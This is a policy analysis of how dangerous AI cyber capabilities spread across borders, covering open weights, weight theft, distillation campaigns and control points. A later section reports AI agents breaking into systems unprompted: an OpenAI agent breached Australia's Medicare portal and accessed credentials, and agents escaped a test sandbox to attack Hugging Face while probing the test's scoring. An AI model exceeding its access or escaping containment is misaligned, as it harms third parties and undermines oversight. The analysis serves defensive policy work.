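Gomes cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that public cloud companies had cloud regions, clusters of data centres sold as one location, in 39 countries. Only 30 of those countries had regions that offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 of the GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide countries into three groups: the "Compute North", whose chips are good enough for training models; the "Compute South", whose chips are suited only to running them; and the "Compute Desert", which covers all the others. The Compute South matters as much as the Compute North for a map of hazards, because an attacker who downloads K3 doesn't need to train anything.

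The figures are two years old and cover only public clouds. A country in the compute desert may still have GPUs at a university, a bank or a mining company. Digital Trends expects larger companies, as well as cloud providers, to be among the first to offer K3 at scale (*China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*). Chips can also arrive unofficially. Gomes reports that US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destinations.

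A lack of local GPUs therefore limits what a country can do on its own territory but gives its hospitals little protection. The criminal group abroad doesn't need hardware in the country, and a resident can rent a server in one of the 30 countries and download K3 straight to it. The weights then never enter the resident's country, and the domestic network carries only short messages to and from the server.

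### One company between the models and their users

Hugging Face is the main place where people find open-weight models. It has also become important to how people run them, because the founding team of llama.cpp, the program that the popular applications LM Studio and Ollama depend on, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Lee and colleagues studied 7,681 changes to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. Individual volunteers made about 65% of the changes in the early months but only about 30% by 2026, as chip makers, model developers and the core team made a larger share.

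Hugging Face now stores the model files and employs the people who maintain the main program for running them at home. That program includes a tool for converting Hugging Face's files and can download models directly from the hub. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. If the purchase goes through, the invented country would depend on one US company for the largest hub, the leading software for running models locally and the most widely used chips.

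Because distribution is concentrated, analysts can find most new releases by monitoring one hub, Hugging Face. But they would lose much of their evidence if Hugging Face removed a model or changed what it publishes about downloads. The code for llama.cpp is public, so anyone can copy and alter it. A group that wanted to avoid Hugging Face altogether could get model files from ModelScope and run them with an old copy of llama.cpp.

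### Will Chinese developers keep publishing weights?

The strongest open-weight models in the government cyber tests have all been Chinese, so the future of this route depends heavily on a few companies and the Chinese government. The Wire China (2026) argues that open weights have suited both so far, but that limits may now be necessary. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about AI's advance in the same speech.

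Moonshot has a practical reason to keep publishing weights. It could not serve everyone who wanted K3, so publishing the weights let other companies supply the machines. The licence may also bring in some money, because the hosting businesses it covers must reach an agreement with Moonshot. K3's licence differs from the one Moonshot used for Kimi K2 in July 2025, which added to a standard open-source licence only a requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. According to Moonshot's announcement, carried in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, anyone may use K3 for internal research or build it into products for end users.

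Developers might stop releasing the weights of their best models because a company with enough computing power could earn more by keeping them private. Alibaba already does this with some of its strongest models. Concern about misuse is another reason to withhold weights, and it led Z.ai to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Washington is also divided over whether to restrict open weights, including Chinese ones.

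Chinese companies seem less likely to stop publishing models entirely than to publish smaller or older ones and sell access to their best. The evidence so far suggests that Moonshot's shortage of computing power gives it a reason to publish, which a larger supply of chips in China could weaken. This judgement concerns only a handful of firms, and a single order from Beijing could overturn it.

Even after a complete stop, people could still compress and retrain K3 and GLM-5.3, and better software around them might make them more capable. New capabilities would take longer to reach the hub because they would have to come from other developers, such as OpenAI, which sells access to its best models instead of publishing them.

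Chinese companies would presumably still sell their best models as hosted services. The invented country's analysts would then have fewer download paths to worry about, but another hosted service to study, which Beijing could cut off much as Washington cut off Fable 5. They could prepare by giving link 2, the publication of weights, a separate expected date for each developer. If Moonshot then changed its policy, they would need to update only one entry in the map.

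## How can a capability arrive without its developer's consent?

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose exclusive control of its model's capabilities. Somebody can steal or leak the weights. A competitor can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Another developer can reach the same capability through its own research. On the invented country's map, theft is link 4 and distillation is link 3. Independent reproduction falls under link 2, because a rival that catches up can publish its own weights.

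| | What the recipient gets | What the recipient still needs | Traces | Likely way into a third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or leak | The whole model | Enough chips, and software that can run the model | A very large outgoing transfer, or a public file | An attack from abroad, or a model hub if somebody posts the weights |
| Distillation | Answers, reasoning or grades for chosen tasks | A good base model, chips and a training team | Accounts, payments and huge numbers of similar requests | The release of the new model |
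| Reproduction | Ideas, and the knowledge that it can be done | Everything it takes to train a model | Chip purchases, hiring, papers and test scores | The release of the new model |

### Stolen and leaked weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets everything the model can do, including skills that nobody has tested for. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes it hard but not impossible to smuggle out. She points out that the thief saves the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and can then modify the model freely.

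A thief who steals a model still has to run it. A closed model as large as Kimi K3 would presumably need similar hardware but would have no public setup guide, so the thief would also have to steal or write the software that runs it.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the usual starting point for discussions of this risk, sorts attackers into five classes: amateurs, professionals looking for easy targets, criminal syndicates and insiders, leading states on routine operations, and leading states on top-priority operations. It defines a matching security level for each class, from SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3, for example, can probably keep out a criminal syndicate but not a determined intelligence service. The criminal group in the invented country's scenario belongs in the syndicate class at most, so SL3 security at the foreign developer would probably stop the group from stealing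 the weights itself.

According to Toner's summary of RAND's findings, developers in 2024 could improve their security immediately in many areas, but would need large, long-term investments to resist sophisticated attackers. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. This target corresponds roughly to SL3. Anthropic set it for itself, so analysts should treat it as a claim to check. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, cites experts who think ordinary commercial products cannot currently defend an internet-connected system against a state.

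Thieves have already taken other secrets from AI companies. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many about Google's AI chips. A few months later, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. Toner lists all three cases. None involved the weights of a leading model, but the Mercor theft was about as large as a file of those weights would be.

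Weights can also leak through people who have permission to use them. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted them on a public forum.

An intelligence service that steals a model has strong reason to keep the theft secret, so the invented country might learn of it only through an attack, if at all. A publicly leaked model would spread like any other open-weight model. The analysts' map links stolen weights only to the criminal group's own machines, so the analysts should add a link from a leak to the model hub. That raises the number of paths from eight to eleven, because the hub leads to a foreign provider, the domestic cloud and the group's machines.

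### Models that nobody has announced

The Cipher Brief argues that the models a developer uses only internally are the most valuable targets, particularly those that can do AI research. It also warns that foreign hackers could know more about these models than US security officials do.

A government that plans around release dates would miss a model stolen before its launch. If somebody steals a model three months before launch, they have the capability before the lag between closed and open-weight models has begun. Outsiders can't distil an internal model because they can't send it requests. They can get the capability only by stealing the model, obtaining a leaked copy, or reproducing it, possibly without knowing that the original exists.

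A thief could also distill a stolen model, using it to train smaller ones. DeepSeek has openly used its large R1 model to teach smaller models to reason, and according to The Cipher Brief, someone who stole a US model could do the same. The smaller models would be weaker but much cheaper to run, so they would be useful to groups that could not afford the hardware for the original.

Governments could ask for more information about internal models. Toner recommends that US developers disclose data on how they use AI internally, though a foreign government would benefit only if that information reached it.

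### How distillation works

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes four ways a stronger model can help train a weaker one. The stronger model can create training data, write out its reasoning, clean up existing data, and grade the weaker model's work.

Suppose a developer has a base model trained on a large part of the internet and wants it to get better at repairing faulty software. The developer collects thousands of faulty programs, or asks a stronger model (the teacher) to generate them. It then sends the programs to the teacher to repair and saves the answers.

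The developer removes duplicates and wrong answers, possibly with the teacher's help, and trains its own model (the student) to imitate the rest. This training is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the student attempts new problems and gets a reward when it succeeds. A computer can check simple answers automatically. But if the task is to translate a large program into another language without breaking any of its features, judging the result takes a capable model, so the teacher can do the grading. A student that has already learned from good examples solves more of the new problems, so it has more successes to learn from.

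The teacher's reasoning is especially useful because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so many US developers hide it.

Distillation is a normal technique. Google distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar. The Chinese companies are accused of distilling US models without permission, which Toner describes as a breach of contract because US developers forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. According to CNAS, opening accounts with false credentials may also be a crime under US law.

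Distillation can't copy a whole model. The student model mostly improves at the tasks its developer chose, and it can't easily learn what the teacher refuses to do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic claims that Z.ai first targeted the cyber skills of Claude Fable, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were too strong. If so, the safeguards on a hosted model also slow the transfer of its hazardous skills, at least by this method.

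A distilled model is also unlikely to keep the teacher model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The distilled model's developer can add its own safeguards, but these won't last if it publishes the weights.

### Traces, and the countries in between

Distillation leaves more evidence than theft does, but no single company sees all of it. AWS, for example, promises not to share customers' inputs or a model's answers with the model's developer, so the developer may miss distillation that goes through AWS. CNAS also describes routing services that spread one customer's requests across several companies.

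A single request usually looks harmless, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same skill. In Alibaba's case, it found that the accounts shared one fixed prompt, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

Countries without a frontier developer can be part of this route. CNAS found that the software resellers use is disproportionately concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and the accounts that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot were mostly in Singapore and Japan. The US State Department has asked its diplomats to raise distillation with other governments, as reported in TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. So a government may learn about a reseller on its territory from US diplomats before its own regulators find it.

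### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that outsiders had been distilling their models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions and collect its models' answers. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but didn't name anyone. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same actors.

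Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning. A third of the total would be about 8 to 21 times as large as that, though CNAS describes even a third as larger "by orders of magnitude". But DeepSeek, one of the three companies, made less than 1% of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it got 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the estimate for R1's fine-tuning data.

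On 22 April the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish this kind of distillation. The bill was still a proposal when CNAS described it on 2 June. In a memorandum issued on 23 April, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" and promised to help US companies defend themselves. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry China's AI developers.

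In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic then accused operators linked to Alibaba, a much larger company, of making 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*). Kumari reports in *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* that Alibaba has denied wrongdoing and that nobody has independently verified the allegations. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times by 25 June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who considers the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

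Anthropic named SenseTime itself in September, along with Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and MiniMax. It attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. The new Alibaba figure can't be added to the one in the June letter because the periods overlap.

Two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

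| Claim | Made by | Independent support |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers distil US models on a large scale | Anthropic, OpenAI, three US agencies | The accusers agree with each other; Google saw similar activity |
| Three companies made 16 million exchanges with Claude | Anthropic | Other firms saw some of the same actors; the count is Anthropic's own |
| Alibaba made 28.8 million exchanges by 5 June | Anthropic | None, according to Kumari |
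| Seven companies distilled Claude | Anthropic | The US agencies named five of the seven |
| Distillation is central to these companies' progress | US agencies | None; nobody has measured the effect |

The agencies may have relied partly on data from the US developers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. I still consider large-scale distillation very likely, but I treat the exact counts as one company's estimates.

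### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main factor in how quickly Chinese companies follow US ones. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, and that Chinese researchers are innovative.

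CNAS gives distillation more weight. It argues that companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in something that didn't work. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as dependent on shortcuts, and small tests by Epoch AI in which distillation improved models' scores on particular benchmarks. In addition, China's industry for supplying expert training data is fairly undeveloped, so the data may be coming from elsewhere.

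This shows that distillation probably helps, but not by how much. A company might pay for distillation because it saves a few months on one skill. CNAS itself explains that outside researchers can't settle the question without training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models do better on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but distillation would produce that pattern and so would concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

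Toner's conclusion seems safer on this evidence, although she testified before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of the summer. The invented country's analysts only need to know whether distillation can transfer the skill of breaking into networks, and the evidence on that is limited. Anthropic says Z.ai used reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 to train its GLM models, while Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's skill at exploiting software flaws to its own further training. Both could be true, since that training may have included distilled data. The analysts should leave link 3 as "possible" until someone shows that a distilled model passes the hospital test.

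### The falling cost of reproduction

A developer can also reproduce a capability without taking anything from its rivals. Even if it knows only that the capability exists, it has reason to think the effort is worthwhile. Published research and experienced staff also help. Toner notes that an important training method may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change employers.

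Matching the capability of an existing model gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find more efficient ways to train. The leading developers use the same improvements to build stronger models, and they spend more on each one because they are competing to be ahead. CNAS cites a projection by Epoch AI that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Researchers disagree about the speed of this fall. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means halving every 6 months. If a capability costs *C* today and its cost halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it costs

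*C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Suppose a model that can pass the hospital test costs $100 million to train today, and that this cost falls as fast as the computing power needed to train it.

| Cost halves every | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | $30 million | 9.8 years |
| 8 months | $12.5 million | 5.6 years |
| 6 months | $6.3 million | 4.2 years |
| 5 months | $3.6 million | 3.5 years |

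Small differences in the halving time change the answer by years. Epoch's estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and hacking ability may not improve at the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the efficiency gains appear only at large scale and that small models have improved much more slowly, so a developer with a small budget may save less than average.

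Distillation also makes these estimates less certain. DeepSeek said it spent about $5.6 million on training, compared with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but its figure covers only the final training of its V3 model and not the preceding research. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that DeepSeek's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. If that is right, some of the cheapest examples of reproduction depended on access to another developer's model, and reproduction would cost more if developers managed to cut off that access.

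For the invented country, the analysts assumed that a criminal group with a few hundred thousand dollars could not train such a model itself. Despite the uncertainty, that assumption holds for their 18-month horizon even under the fastest estimate in the table. A wealthy developer can catch up within months, so the analysts can concentrate on who might publish a model that the group could download.

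## How can harm arrive when nobody in the jurisdiction has the model?

An AI capability can harm a country even when the developer, host and operator are all abroad and only the target is local. Sometimes a person orders the attack, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during training or testing without being told to.

### Spying through a hosted model

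In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Over about ten days the company traced the operation, closed the group's accounts and warned the affected organisations. It told the public in November.

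Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. The percentage is therefore a better guide to how few staff the group needed than to who was in charge.

Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic gave no exact number. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

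Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that other defenders could use to check the story and look for the same attackers. Some researchers also questioned how much the model had added, since the group relied mostly on widely available hacking tools. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. A foreign group probably did use Claude in this way, but the 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate.

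GTG-1002 attacked through an account on a hosted service, which is link 8 on the invented country's map. A state-backed group could evidently use that link in 2025. The case doesn't show whether criminals who need a model that passes the hospital test could use it too, because the test allows no human help after the first instruction.

Some of the targeted countries' governments may have learned of the attack only because Anthropic told them. If the group had run a downloaded model, no developer could have warned the governments.

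Official statistics don't yet show how common such attacks are. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings of potentially malicious activity in a year, up 80% from the year before. ASD calls AI the "defining force" of that year's threats, but the total includes attacks both with and without AI. The agency also described a newer threat, the unintended actions of AI agents.

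### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance programme, Medicare, had a website where researchers could look up aggregate statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental internal model a research task that led it there. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026) reports that the model had to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

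Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament in November. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, got past its restrictions and retrieved public and non-public data. This happened on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in eastern Australia, so published accounts give both dates.

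OpenAI's later review found that the agent had examined source code and accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The portal is separate from the systems that hold personal claims, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the intrusion, which OpenAI found in August when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, and the Australian documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, Australian time. The company then waited four weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It explained the delay by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI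 took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company notified Australia.

The notice arrived by email at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, in a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. They began checking it on Monday, and on Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, told ASD and took the portal offline.

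| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the portal's shutdown | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

The portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the agent got in, and anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. For 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the flaw and the Australian government did not. If OpenAI had sent its email within three days of recording the intrusion, Services Australia could have closed the portal 26 days sooner. Faster reporting would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the intrusion.

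The government was also slow to share the news internally. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Albanese told the public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called the incident possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. GTG-1002 had also targeted government agencies, so it may be safer to call this the first known case in which nobody ordered the hack.

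### Early accounts that changed

In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had accessed.

The reported number of affected websites also changed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Marles at first described the agent's contact with three other bodies as "entirely normal". They were the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian Department of Health and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites in general, and Anews reports that the company named all four bodies. By a parliamentary hearing on 6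 October, the count was at least five websites.

An early notice is better than a complete one months later. But a government that receives an early notice should record it as the developer's first account and ask for an update, especially before telling the public that other systems are safe.

### The hearing and the review

At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee on AI that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that the portal was poorly secured and that a weaker model might also have breached it.

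OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents, using around 7,000 GPUs at a cost of over $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report. They acknowledged that notifying was currently at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

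On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid government review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The government hasn't published the review's findings. According to headlines, Australia would make reporting mandatory, but the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government "consider" doing so. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Until parliament passes a law, an Australian analyst should record notice from developers as voluntary.

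Whether the intrusion was illegal also remains unsettled. HeadTopics says that the agent broke no current law, while ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) calls the question unclear. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### When the victim notices first

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, about three weeks after the one in Australia, but became public first. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. They had broken out of a closed environment where the company was testing their cyber skills.

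METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, so they chose their target for reasons that had little to do with what an ordinary attacker would want. Hugging Face is a US company, and the attack may not have crossed a border, but the same test could have led the agents to attack a company in any country.

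Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in Australia during the review that followed. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, Services Australia might still be running the flawed portal.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported incidents dating back to April, in evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly.

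### What changes on the map

In the invented country, neither the register of fourteen AI firms nor customer checks at the two GPU clouds would affect these pathways. GTG-1002 had accounts with a foreign company. The Medicare agent didn't need an account, because its developer was running it. OpenAI had not released the model to anyone, so blocking foreign AI services or banning downloads would not have helped either.

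The analysts' map treats criminal groups as the actor, so they need a second map for a developer's own AI agent. The most important link on the second map runs directly from a foreign test environment to a network in the country. The analysts can mark that link as open because a comparable one led into Australia.

Some fields in the link's record need to change. The cost to the attacker and the skill required don't matter when nobody has decided to attack. The number of runs matters more. If a developer carries out a billion runs and one in ten million ends in an intrusion, it will cause 100 intrusions, even though almost every run is harmless. (OpenAI's own figures don't give a real rate, because one run can affect several organisations and the company is still searching.)

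The record also needs a field for notification delay, divided into the three stages in the Medicare table. The time to discovery depends on how closely the developer watches its agents and whether the target keeps and reads useful logs. The time to notice depends on when the developer decides to give notice, and the time to response depends on the government. An average of the three would hide that Australia's own delay was the shortest.

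Even short delays may matter. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. HeadTopics, which reported his figures, gives no source for them. If they are even roughly right, an email left unread for 36 hours would be read too late.

The inventory of foreign developers must also include their test environments. For each one, analysts would want to know whether the agents can reach the internet, which safeguards are on, who monitors the runs and whether the developer has promised to report incidents. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* warns that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access, time or safeguards change, so a score from one test is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. Developers publish few of these details,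 so most entries will start as "unknown". The dates also change, because a model can act through this route as soon as its developer starts testing it.

The analysts can learn more about the systems at home. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, and the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory*, official guidance for Australian agencies, identifies such systems as a greater risk in the era of frontier AI. In the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the intelligence alliance told organisations to reduce their exposure. The statement came out on 22 June, a few days after the agent had entered the portal and weeks before anyone knew about the intrusion.

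The agent was looking for statistics, and all four of the bodies that OpenAI named publish them. A list of likely targets for criminals would begin with hospitals and banks, and might leave out a site that publishes spending on skin medicines. The invented country's list should therefore include old public websites that hold nothing worth stealing. For each one, it should record who can take the site offline and which address a foreign company would find if it wanted to report a problem. The hospital's page of waiting times should also be on the list, especially if it runs on the same server as the bookings.

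## Where can a jurisdiction inspect or close a pathway?

A control point is a place on a pathway where someone can observe, delay or stop a capability's movement. Observing, delaying and stopping each require a different legal power, and a government that has one often lacks the others. For example, Services Australia could have taken its Medicare portal offline at any time, and it did so on the day its staff confirmed the flaw. It didn't know earlier that it had a reason to, because no Australian law obliged OpenAI to report what its agent had done.

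### From the developer to the user

The developer's home government usually has the most power over a model. In June, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in response to a single letter from the United States government. The letter's legal basis is uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a person abroad. Other governments have leverage over a developer only if it wants something from them, such as access to their customers.

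A government can put pressure on a model hub that has offices or business on its territory. The United States can pressure Hugging Face, but a US order would not bind ModelScope, which is Chinese. The EU has recently tried similar pressure on other distribution channels. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, took effect on 2 December. On the same day, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading. A regulator could ask a model hub similar questions.

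Inference providers are subject to the laws of the countries where they do business. The Netherlands and Singapore have some influence because several of the largest providers of open-weight models were based there in 2025. The country that hosts a data centre has power over the GPU clouds running in it. Power over new chips is mostly held by the United States, which can license Nvidia's exports. Police can investigate end users who live in their country.

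| Control point | Who has power over it | To obtain information | To delay | To stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its home government; the EU, if the model is on the EU market | Demand documents, test results and incident reports | Require tests or a licence before release | Withdraw a hosted model; nobody can recall published weights |
| Hub | Countries where it has offices or business | Demand upload records and download logs | Ask it to hold a file back during tests | Remove the file; other hubs and existing copies remain |
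| Inference provider | Countries where it has offices or machines | Demand account and payment records, and requests if it keeps them | Require customer checks | Close accounts or drop a model; customers can go elsewhere |
| Cloud and hardware | The country with the data centre; the United States for most advanced chips | Demand customer records and data on chip use | Require customer checks; restrict chip sales | Close accounts; chips already sold keep working |
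| User | The country where the user lives | Search a device under a warrant | Seize equipment | Arrest and prosecute |

Governments can get information at every point on a pathway, but the power to close it works best early. Once a developer has published a model's weights, intervening at any later point stops only one company's customers or one user.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

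The EU's AI Act applies to a developer anywhere in the world once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether as a paid service or a free download. General-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks. Developers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control among the risks they must address. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

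Publishing the weights does not remove these duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that some models under open licences are exempt from part of the paperwork, but models with systemic risk are not. Providers have extra time to comply for models that were on the market before the rules began in August 2025.

The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in training as

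6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the line at about 16 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a large model. A laptop model with 7 billion parameters would need about 240 trillion. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, but it has to notice the model first.

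Gomes finds a larger gap in the treatment of altered models. A person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guidelines set that bar too high to catch minor adjustments. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so the people who make a model more dangerous can remain outside these rules. (Criminal law may still apply to them.)

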